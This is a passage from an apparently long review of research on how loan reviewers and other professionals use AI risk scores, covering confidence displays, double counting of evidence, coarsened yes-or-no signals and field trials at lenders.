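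For that, the reviewer and the model must make mistakes on different files. If both are wrong about an applicant in a yes-or-no decision, they agree, so nothing prompts the reviewer to look again. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by removing marital status from the AI's inputs and telling these participants that they had a fact the AI lacked. They followed the AI as often as the other participants did. They may have been right to, because the AI's accuracy had fallen only from 84% to 83%. Marital status added little to the other seven facts, whereas the car buyer's signed contract for a better-paid job could change the estimate of her risk considerably.

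Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, ran a similar income task with 112 people but chose cases so that people and the AI weren't always unsure about the same ones. Each participant judged 16 cases, four for each combination of high or low human confidence and high or low AI confidence. On their own, participants were about as accurate as the AI, which was right 75% of the time. The AI's help improved their accuracy mainly when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When they were confident and the AI's confidence was low, their accuracy barely changed.

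This improvement fits the condition that errors must differ, but it is weak evidence for displaying confidence, because the same improvement appeared in a group that saw only the AI's answer. People who feel unsure may accept advice more readily, which helps whenever the adviser is good at the cases they find hard. Participants' own confidence also had about three times as much effect as the AI's confidence on how much they said they relied on the AI.

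### Eight loan applications

Of these experiments, the one closest to a reviewer's job used loan applications. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, recruited 288 people online, most of whom had little or no experience of approving loans. Each participant decided eight practice applications, learning the correct answer after each one, and then eight more without feedback. They received £2.70 plus 12 pence for every correct decision in the second set.

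The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group saw only the application. Another also saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all of this and one kind of explanation:

- three similar applications and what the AI recommended for them
- a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the recommendation
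- an if-then rule that matched the recommendation
- three altered versions of the application that would have led to a different recommendation, known as counterfactuals

In the second set, the AI's confidence was either low (9% to 43%) or high (68% to 85%). Participants who saw the AI's advice followed it in about 84% of high-confidence cases and 61% of low-confidence cases. The individual cases show that this did little to help them separate good advice from bad.

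| AI's confidence | AI's advice | Correct decision | Participants who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accept | Accept | 90% |
| High | Reject | Reject | 85% |
| High | Accept | Reject | 85% |
| High | Reject | Accept | 73% |
| Low | Accept | Accept | 71% |
| Low | Accept | Accept | 56% |
| Low | Reject | Reject | 44% |
| Low | Accept | Reject | 72% |

Most participants followed wrong advice when the AI's confidence was high (over-reliance), and between 29% and 56% rejected correct advice when its confidence was low (under-reliance). But 72% still followed the one wrong recommendation that came with low confidence. This was only one case, so the reason may be specific to that application, which perhaps looked sound to participants too.

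The choice of cases explains part of this result. Cau and Spano deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right in only five of the eight cases. It was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants who sensibly relied more on high-confidence advice were therefore relying more on the less accurate half. Overall, participants with AI advice were right about 52% of the time, but would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had always followed it.

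The percentages were also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated them from a measure of how much the model's limited knowledge contributed to its uncertainty, and did not calibrate them, so a score of 9% did not mean the AI had a 9% chance of being right. If it had, people should have done the opposite of what the AI recommended. A lender that shows reviewers an unexplained "confidence" figure risks the same misunderstanding.

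None of the explanations made participants significantly more accurate by the strict standard the researchers had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest and made people more likely to follow correct advice, although participants found them harder to understand than the charts. High confidence also made the task feel easier. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), participants rated high-confidence cases at about 3.3 and low-confidence ones at about 3.7. Among the high-confidence cases, the two with wrong advice felt about as easy as the two with correct advice, so a reviewer's impression that a file was easy is weak evidence that the decision was right.

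The experiment's design limits what lenders can conclude from it. Participants decided only once, after seeing the AI's advice, so some of those who agreed with it would have made the same decision without it. The experiment also scored decisions against whether the application in the dataset had been accepted, not whether the borrower repaid. It therefore doesn't show whether people can recognise a bad loan, though it does show how a confidence score influences them when they review a loan file.

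### Percentages and frequencies

If people misread percentages, a different format might help. Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 members of the public, none of them trained in diagnosing skin cancer. Each looked at 15 photographs of moles, three of them cancerous, and gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

- the AI's answer alone
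- the model's raw confidence, such as "82"
- its calibrated confidence, such as "72"
- the calibrated figure as a frequency, stating that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign and that 51 of those 72 really would be

When participants disagreed with the AI, those who saw the frequency display were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was high. In the other three groups, the AI's confidence had no detectable effect on switching. When a participant and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw no confidence score, but fell by about 3 points in the frequency group.

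However, no display protected people from bad advice. Among participants who had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, 44% gave up their answer with no score shown, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. The groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance. Across all four groups, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 53% of the time, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

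Switching so indiscriminately had a drawback, because even beginners noticed things that the AI missed. In one photograph, 86% of participants recognised a cancer that the AI had called benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Participants' errors differed from the AI's, as the condition requires, but their final answers were right only 67% of the time, compared with 53% for participants alone and 80% for the AI alone.

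The frequency sentence was odd. If a calibrated model gives 72% confidence that a mole is benign, about 72 of 100 similar moles are benign. The 51 comes from applying the 72% again, to those 72 moles. People may have responded to the frequency format, the lower number or the length of the sentence, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants in that group also didn't feel that they understood the AI's uncertainty any better than participants who saw percentages did.

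Percentages influence people in some settings, as they did in Cau and Spano's loan task. But high and low scores in that task were at least 25 points apart, whereas the calibrated scores for the moles were mostly close to their average of 80%. Files that reach a credit reviewer also tend to have similar scores. At the car buyer's bank, they all have a PD between 6% and 15%. A plain frequency such as "12 in 100 borrowers like her default" is therefore worth testing with reviewers, but there is little evidence that it would improve their decisions.

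### Ranges and AI-written text

Showing an uncertainty range creates further difficulties. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts. Each forecast was a line, and some versions added a shaded band to mark the range of likely values. A note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

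The staff were very good at naming the days that needed a change of plan, averaging at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right days. When asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50, often because they looked at how high the band was instead of how wide. Adding the band lowered their average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, and one participant asked what to do with the uncertainty.

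The sample was tiny and the task was not lending, but the participants were professionals working with the kind of information they use every day. Credit reviewers could make a similar mistake by treating an applicant whose probability of default (PD) ranges from 2% to 25% as a 25% risk, instead of finding out more about her.

None of these experiments tested conformal sets, which list the outcomes that a model can't rule out. A loan has only two outcomes, so a reviewer who saw the set "repay or default" would learn less from it than from the PD.

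Lenders that use AI to draft loan memos also have to decide how finely to mark uncertainty in the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step in the reasoning or for each word. All participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept the answer.

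Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% without marking. Marking each step did not change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. They clicked on a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web less. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups and did not differ significantly.

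The researchers suggest that people who saw uncertainty for each step felt able to judge the answer without outside sources. That would be a problem in a credit department. A reviewer who sees "stable employment" marked as 90% certain in a memo might be less likely to open the employment contract, which is the only thing that could settle the matter. The experiment used medical questions and people without medical jobs, so lenders would have to check whether their own staff react the same way.

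### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

Professionals have these problems too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five highly experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

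The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their performance on average. Seeing the probabilities helped when the AI's confidence was high and hurt when it was low. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. Radiologists' assessments improved when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

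Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. In the researchers' analysis, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but treating the two opinions as independent can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

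The same arithmetic applies to a loan. The car buyer's PD of 12% corresponds to odds of default of 12 to 88. If a reviewer thinks her low salary doubles those odds, they become 24 to 88, a PD of about 21%. But the model has already used her salary, so the reviewer has counted it twice. If her new contract, which the model has not seen, halves the original odds, they become 6 to 88, a PD of about 6%, well below the bank's 10% cutoff.

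This finding is more likely to apply to credit than most results from lay participants. The participants were professionals who received actual probabilities, and in the researchers' model they weigh the cost of a false alarm against that of a missed disease, much as a lender weighs a lost customer against a default. The overlap between the reviewer's information and the model's may be even greater in lending, where the reviewer often reads the form that supplied the model's inputs. The benefit of the clinical history suggests that reviewers contribute most when they have additional information.

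Like the radiologists, participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) kept giving weight to their initial assessments even though the AI, which gave recommendations without exact probabilities, was often more accurate. Cao and colleagues' participants readily switched to wrong answers, but the two findings are compatible because a person can give advice too little weight on average and still accept it when it is wrong. Simply telling reviewers to trust the model more, or less, would therefore not solve the problem.

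Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and compared how confident they were without AI with how often they were right. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. The effects were small. Average accuracy on yes-or-no diagnoses rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a typical difference in how well confidence matched accuracy was associated with an additional gain of about half a percentage point. The link was not statistically significant under some other measures of the match, and it doesn't show that improving a person's self-assessment would make the AI more useful to them.

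### From these tasks to a loan file

In the income tasks, Zhang and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI was right, and Papantonis and Belle told theirs during practice. This quick feedback gave participants a chance to notice where the AI tended to fail. Credit reviewers get such feedback late or, for declined applicants, not at all, so they may be less selective than Zhang and colleagues' participants about when to rely on the AI, even with an equally accurate score.

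A lender may also need a higher probability than most of these tasks required. In most of them, the best answer was simply the more likely one, and people in the first income experiment began to follow the AI more when its confidence passed 80%. The car buyer's bank needs a 90% chance of repayment to approve a loan, so a reviewer with the same habit could approve applications that the bank should decline.

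The stakes were also lower in the experiments, where a wrong answer cost participants a few cents. A reviewer may have to defend a bad loan to a manager, which could make them check files more carefully or follow the model to protect themselves. Experiments with small bonuses can't show which effect is stronger.

Most participants also had to decide using only the facts on the screen. A reviewer can call an employer or ask for a bank statement to get the kind of information that Zhang and colleagues' participants lacked. Those participants' failure to become more accurate is therefore a poor guide to what a reviewer with time to make enquiries could achieve, though it is a better guide to how a reviewer would do with ten minutes and the same form as the model.

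## Experiments with loan professionals

Most of the people in the experiments described so far had never approved a loan. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested 149 loan specialists in the United States. Seeing the model's estimate as a percentage barely improved the specialists' decisions, though a lender might expect its own staff to use the estimate better than laypeople because they know which facts matter and have seen loans go bad. The specialists did better when they saw only whether the estimate was above or below 50%.

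### Sixty applications and five displays

The participants were loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years in the field. Dreyfuss and Hoong found about two thirds of them through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. Another quarter came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, where the researchers screened out people who couldn't show they knew the work. A fifth of the participants had used the kind of AI that lenders use to predict repayment, and about a quarter had never used any AI.

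Each participant judged 60 real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. An application showed eight facts: the size of the loan, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three outside credit scores. Participants estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time and then approved or denied the loan. The first ten applications were practice. The other 50 came in five blocks of ten, in random order, and each block used a different display:

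- the application alone
- the application and the AI's score from 0 to 100
- the application and a message saying whether the score was above or below 30
- the same kind of message with a threshold of 50
- the same kind of message with a threshold of 70

The score was the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, so a score of 88 meant a 12% probability of default. Dreyfuss and Hoong trained the model on about 300,000 Home Credit borrowers, and its AUC was 0.79.

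Before the main blocks, participants received a briefing on the share of applicants who repay, their own results in the practice round, the data the model had learned from, the meaning of the score, the model's accuracy, and the typical scores of people who repaid and people who didn't. They could reopen this information at any time, and the instructions made clear that the model had used every fact on the application. The experiment therefore tests how well prepared professionals are after a short briefing. It can't show whether the briefing helped, because it had no group without one.

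Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, on top of a fee of $16 to $40 for about an hour's work. They missed out on the same 10 cents whether they approved a borrower who then failed to pay or refused one who would have paid. The best policy was therefore to approve any applicant with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and most participants followed it based on their own estimates of that chance. Their mistakes came mainly from errors in those estimates.

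### How accurate the decisions were

| What decided the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Specialist with the application alone | 68% |
| Specialist with the AI's score | 70% |
| Specialist told whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Specialist told whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Specialist told whether the score was above 70 | 67% |
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Following the AI every time | 82% |

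The two-point difference between the application alone and the full score could easily be due to chance. The message with a threshold of 50 was significantly better than every other display, although it contained less information than the score. Participants also took around 43 seconds per application with this message, about three seconds less than with the score.

Most of the improvement over the full score came from participants refusing fewer good applicants. Out of 100 decisions with the score, participants wrongly refused about 15 applicants and wrongly approved another 15. With the message, they wrongly refused 12 and wrongly approved 13.

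The message helped most when participants were unsure. When their first estimate was between 34% and 66%, they were right 73% of the time with the message and 66% with the score. When they started out pessimistic, at 33% or below, they were right only about 58% of the time, whatever the screen showed. They refused nearly all of these applicants, although almost half would have repaid.

The messages with thresholds of 30 and 70 show that the improvement didn't come from simplicity alone. A threshold of 70 gives a "no" to an applicant with a 65% chance of repaying as well as to one with a 5% chance, so anyone who follows it refuses a good customer. A threshold of 30 gives a "yes" to people who will probably default. Participants partly allowed for this, approving more applicants despite a "no" when the threshold was 70 than when it was 30, but they didn't adjust enough to do better overall.

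### Too little weight, or the same evidence twice

In this experiment, applicants whom participants rated highly repaid no more often than applicants with the same score whom they rated poorly. The right policy was therefore to ignore their own impressions and approve every applicant who scored above 50. Instead, participants required a higher score when they disliked an application and accepted a lower one when they liked it.

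Dreyfuss and Hoong discuss two errors that could produce this, and Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists made both: they gave the AI too little weight and treated their own reading as independent of the AI's. A formula that uses odds shows how the two errors work:

odds of repayment = prior odds × (AI evidence)^*α* × own evidence

The prior odds come from the base rate. If two in three applicants repay, the prior odds are 2:1. The AI evidence is the ratio of how common a score is among people who repay to how common it is among people who don't. If a score is four times as common among people who don't repay, the ratio is 1:4. The exponent *α* is the weight the reviewer gives the AI. It is 1 for someone who uses the evidence correctly and less than 1 for someone who underweights it.

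Double counting enters through the last term, which should include only what the reviewer's reading adds to the AI's evidence. If the reviewer has seen nothing that the model hasn't already used, the term should equal 1 and drop out.

Suppose the prior odds of repayment are 2:1 and the AI evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1:4. The reviewer likes the application. Impressions this good are three times as common among people who repay as among those who don't, so the reviewer's impression, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3:1.

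| How the reviewer combines the evidence | Calculation | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, because the reading adds nothing | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Treats the reading as independent | 2 × 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Gives the AI half its weight (*α* = ½) and leaves out the reading | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 50% |
| Makes both errors | 2 × 1/2 × 3 = 3 | 75% |

A reviewer who counts the same evidence twice sees an applicant with a 33% chance of repaying as having a 60% chance, and under the experiment's rules approves the loan instead of refusing it. The reviewer's impression may well have been accurate, since a steady job is a good sign, but the model had already included the job in its 33% estimate.

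A reviewer's reading of an application usually contains some information that the model lacked and some that it already had. If the reviewer spent half an hour on the applicant's bank statements and found something that justified multiplying the odds by 1.5, the new odds would be 0.75, a probability of 43%. To make this adjustment correctly, the reviewer has to judge how much of a favourable impression comes from facts that the model lacked, which is much harder than knowing what the score means.

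Reviewers can also count the base rate twice. The 33% on the screen already includes the prior odds of 2:1. A reviewer who has been told that two thirds of applicants repay, and who raises the score to account for this, gets 50%.

The experiment offers some evidence about which error mattered more. Participants answered a question about a bicycle factory in which either a human inspector or an equally accurate AI labels a bicycle defective. Some gave the AI's label less weight than the inspector's. The 36 participants who gave the AI the most weight relative to the inspector were right about 74% of the time with either the score or the message, so simplifying the score did not improve their accuracy. The other participants were right about 69% of the time with the score and 75% with the message.

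A separate puzzle tested double counting. Ann estimates the weight of a bucket of water by looking at it, Charlie makes an estimate that already takes Ann's into account, and the participant has to combine the two. Performance on this puzzle did not predict who gained from the message, which weakly suggests that underweighting is a larger problem than double counting. The evidence is weak because each puzzle was a single question about something other than loans, and someone who solves this one may still not notice that the model used the same payslip they did.

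### How a cruder message can help

Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that a yes-or-no message groups borderline scores with extreme ones. The applicant in the example has a score of 33, but if the screen shows only "below 50", applicants with scores of 5 or 10 get the same message. Suppose the group's average is 20, which is odds of 1:4. The reviewer who double counts still multiplies by 3, but from this lower starting point gets 3:4, or 43%, and correctly refuses, so the error no longer changes the decision.

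The same thing happens with scores above 50, where most of the improvement occurred. Someone who dislikes an application may refuse it when shown a score of 55, because 55 looks like weak support. The message "Above 50" is more persuasive because it is also used for applicants who score 95. Participants generally followed the message when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between 40% and 90%, and otherwise went with their own view.

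Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best place for the line is usually close to the point at which someone who saw only the score would switch from refusing to approving. That point is the lender's ordinary cutoff, which is a repayment score of 50 when both mistakes cost the same and 90 at the car buyer's bank. The result is approximate, and it holds when moving the line slightly would change few people's willingness to follow the message and when the applications on which people follow it are much like the rest.

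Many lenders already use similar displays. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite the underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, which sort applications into categories such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible". The traffic light in the German interviews works similarly.

### What the message hides from a reviewer who knows more

Dreyfuss and Hoong deliberately gave the participants no additional information. They argue that lending models increasingly have all the information an underwriter has. That may be true of a standard application, but not of the man whose pension would start in ten months or the car buyer with a signed contract for a better job.

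Losing this detail could lead reviewers like hers to decline applicants they would otherwise approve. Her PD is 12%, so a contract that halves her odds of default lowers it to about 6%, well inside the bank's cutoff. But if the screen shows only "above the cutoff", and applicants above the cutoff have an average PD of 25%, a reviewer who starts from that average and halves the odds arrives at about 14% and declines her. The contract halves the odds in both cases, but the second reviewer can't see how close she already was to approval.

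A reviewer at her bank could infer more than that. The software automatically declines everyone above 15%, so a referred applicant above the cutoff must have a PD between 10% and 15%. This makes the message less misleading but removes most of its advantage, since a "no" then covers only borderline applicants and not hopeless ones. Participants in the experiment saw the whole range of scores, so the gain may well be smaller at a lender whose software has already decided the clear cases, which is the usual arrangement when people review consumer loans.

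A lender could first show the reviewer which side of the cutoff the applicant is on, then let the reviewer open the exact PD when they have new information to add. This compromise seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison has several strengths. The participants do this work for a living, everyone used all five displays, and the message beat the full score in each of the five blocks. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2024), in *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, also registered the experiment before collecting any data and predicted that the threshold of 50 would do best. Their registered abstract already described the improvement as something the experiment shows.

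The size of the effect is less certain. The published margin of error puts the four-point gain over the full score between roughly one and seven points. Adjusting for which applications each person saw under each display reduces the gain to about three points. These calculations use 7,450 decisions, but the paper does not mention allowing for each participant having made 50 of them. Among the 96 participants recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted gain was 1.8 points and no longer statistically significant, although the message was still clearly better than no AI.

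The applications may be a bigger weakness. The published figures fit a single set of 50 applications, of which 33 were repaid (66%) and the AI judged 41 correctly (82%). If so, the AI's 82% rests on very few loans, and another 50 could plausibly have given anything from about 70% to 90%. None of the applicants with scores from 0 to 33 repaid, although one in four applicants with a calibrated score of 25 should, so low scores on these loans were even stronger evidence against repayment than their values implied. Any display that persuades people to follow the AI will look better if the AI happens to do well on the set of loans used.

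On applications with scores between 34 and 66, participants were right 58% of the time with the score, 61% with no AI and 66% with the message. The AI's luck on these loans probably contributed to the message's advantage, because a calibrated score in that band could be right at most 66% of the time on its own. Seeing an exact percentage near the middle may also confuse people.

Other findings about who benefits are less reliable. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that when the message replaced the score, men gained 4.8 points and women 1.4. But the simple averages in their appendix, which cover most of the same decisions, show women gaining 6 points and men less than 4. They also report that less experienced specialists were 8 points less accurate without AI, but the simple averages for that condition are 67.4% for the less experienced half and 68.5% for the more experienced half. Because these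 differences depend so much on the method of calculation, a lender shouldn't use them to decide which staff see which display.

The payment scheme also limits how far the results apply to a bank. It treated refusing a good customer as equal in cost to a default, and most of the gain came from refusing fewer good customers. For the car buyer's bank, refusing a good customer costs far less than a default. The experiment also had a higher share of borrowers who failed to pay on time, a third compared with about a fifth in the Lending Club data. Participants who could choose their own threshold mostly picked one above 50. The researchers attribute this to loan specialists learning to look for clearly good applicants. A high threshold would also be a sensible habit for anyone who usually works where defaults cost more than refusals.

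As in the lay experiments, the bonuses were small, and participants could expect only three or four dollars from them in total. Some may have found it more satisfying to use their own judgement than to earn a few more cents by following the model.

Outside lending, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI's help. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that simplified signals brought no benefit over the full probability in that study. The participants were members of the public and the task was different, so this result and the one from lending can both be right. Because the results differ, a lender should test a simplified display on its own staff and files before replacing the PD with it.

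Asking staff which display they prefer is an imperfect substitute for such a test. For their last two decisions in the experiment, 69 participants chose the full score, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI. There was some sign that people picked what suited them. Of those who had done best without AI, 57% chose to have none, and of those who had done best with the full score, 53% chose it. But of those who had done best with a message, only 31% chose a message, and half chose the full score. Ten decisions per display are also too few to identify anyone's best display reliably.

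### The second experiment

Because participants varied widely in their responses, Dreyfuss and Hoong used the data to estimate which threshold would suit each person. Their model kept the threshold at 50 for 55% of participants, raised it to 70 for 30% and lowered it to 30 for 15%. Based on simulated specialist decisions on 1,000 further applications, the model predicted that these changes would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points.

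Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment to test the prediction. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists, learn each one's habits in a first stage and give half of them a personal threshold in the second. The registry entry, last updated at the end of May 2025, still lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results. The materials also include a display with two thresholds, at 50 and 70, which would resemble a traffic light more closely than anything in the first experiment.

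Ruru Hoong's MIT Sloan faculty profile lists a newer version of the paper, from September 2025. The abstract on Dreyfuss's website in 2026 reports the same main result but no longer mentions personal thresholds, which remain an untested idea.

The researchers also said in the 2025 paper that they were running experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant. These may be more useful to lenders than the first experiment, because they would test reviewers on cases where reviewers have something to contribute.

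### Fair and discriminatory advice

The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study had a good model but used it too little. The European Commission studied a different risk, that professionals may go along with a model that treats some applicants unfairly. Its researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for an online experiment. Participants chose whom to lend to or hire from a pool of applicants, with recommendations from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. Some participants later replayed the experiment while thinking aloud, or joined interviews and workshops.

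Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so having a person make the final choice did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

The Commission's summaries combine the results for lending and hiring, so they don't establish how bank staff alone behaved. A lender can eventually compare its decisions with repayments, while an employer has no equally clear measure of whether it chose the right person, so professionals in the two fields may have learned to treat advice differently. For lending, the combined result supports at most a warning that credit reviewers may not notice a biased model, and it doesn't measure how often they would miss one. Participants received recommendations, and the summaries don't describe any confidence scores, so the study provides little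 evidence about how people interpret a PD.

A single file seldom reveals this kind of bias, so it isn't surprising that people missed it. Suppose a model sets every woman's PD three percentage points too high. The car buyer's true PD would then be 9%, within the cutoff, but her reviewer would see 12% and a file that looks consistent with it. Understanding what a PD means would not help the reviewer catch the error, which shows up only when the lender's analysts check calibration for women separately. Reviewers need to hear the result of that check.

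Knowing about the bias might still not be enough. In the interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when they could override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends written guidelines for overrides, training in the use of AI tools, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals respond to what participants and experts said. The experiment varied the AI's fairness but did not compare staff with and without this support.

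## Field trials and loan records from working lenders

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had no information that the model lacked. At work, a loan officer can phone the applicant or ask for another document, but may also have a sales target and a queue of other files. Evidence from working lenders suggests that officers improve on a model mainly when they find information it lacks, and that targets, habits and long hours can cancel the benefit.

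### Car loans decided with and without people

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human and automated underwriting on 140,000 randomly assigned applications for car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, or about 93 defaults for every 100 among the same number of loans underwritten by people. The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, which probably accounts for some of the extra profit.

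According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. They fell behind on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly steady. Yet many lenders, including the banks in the ECB's workshops, send these riskier, more complex loans to people.

Incentives may explain part of the gap. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the car-loan underwriters as having an incentive to underprice loans to win customers. Indarte (2021) notes in a discussion of the experiment that people did worst where the gains from manipulating the decision were largest.

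The trial compared people with full automation, so it doesn't show how the underwriters would have done if they had seen the algorithm's estimate. Jansen and colleagues explain in a supplement that the underwriters worked from guidelines that simplified how to weigh factors such as income and credit score. A reviewer who sees an accurate PD has a better starting point. Still, the result suggests that a file's difficulty alone is a poor reason to trust a person over a model.

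### A slider for the credit limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of giving lenders more freedom to depart from a model they continued to use. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network estimates the probability that a customer will pay on time. Credit2B converts this probability into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit.

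At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. They were told by email and in a webinar to use it when they had private information about a customer. Over the next three months, their departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more than those of the other suppliers. Their increases were much larger than their cuts.

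The customers of suppliers with the slider also improved more in payment promptness and later credit scores. But this difference came entirely from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. The suppliers' own knowledge seems to have helped only where the model had little data, as is also the case for a loan applicant with a thin credit file.

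*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a journal editorial, describes a similar result outside lending. A US car-parts chain let staff adjust the sales forecasts that its stock-ordering algorithm used, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. Products with little sales history were among those that benefited most.

The suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks when they were competing for a customer, but they also gained more orders. An analyst looking only at late payments would count those decisions as mistakes, although the suppliers may have been willing to accept some late payments to win the sales.

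Three months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and one of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The trial also can't separate the effect of the slider from that of the instructions, because the same suppliers received both. The instruction to depart from the model only for private information may have mattered as much as the slider.

### Overrides prompted by inconsistent reasons

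In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu looked more closely at which overrides help. Evaluators at a lender first decided each application alone, then again after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

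Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right. The improvement came from the fairly few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

Evaluators were most likely to correctly disagree with the algorithm when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Suppose the car buyer's bank showed reasons, and its software recommended declining her for low income but also listed high income from a second job as a minor factor. A reviewer who noticed this would know to check her income, and might find that the software had missed part of her pay.

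Evaluators also disagreed more with the algorithm when their way of deciding differed from its method, but those disagreements didn't add value. Besides making different mistakes from the AI, the condition from the lay experiments, reviewers therefore need to be able to tell which of the two is wrong in a given case.

Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons helped when they had plenty of information about the applicant and did harm when they had little. This may be why explanations did so little for Cau and Spano's participants, who had few facts to check them against. Lu said that in his trial the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made them better at choosing when to disagree.

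Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 facts about an applicant, such as income and repayment history. Others saw about 70, including online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited entertainment venues. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, an article from the school where Lu works, gives these default rates:

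| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts, the AI's advice and its reasons | 3.1% |

Evaluators did better than the AI only when they had both the extra facts and its reasons. Lu and Zhang concluded that the combination made people reconsider facts they had overlooked. But a lender can also lower its default rate by approving fewer people, so the rates alone don't prove that the evaluators judged applicants better.

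The same combination reduced a gender gap. The AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and evaluators who saw its reasons tended to correct for this. In the European Commission's experiment, by contrast, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The results may differ because the microloan evaluators could see which fact was causing the problem.

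### What officers learned in half an hour

Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese small-business lender that has tried three ways of making loan decisions. Loan officers made them until 2020, then an AI system made them alone until mid-2023. The company brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and after competition pushed it towards a wider range of customers.

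The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who typically meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who took the application. The officer makes the final decision and records the reasons.

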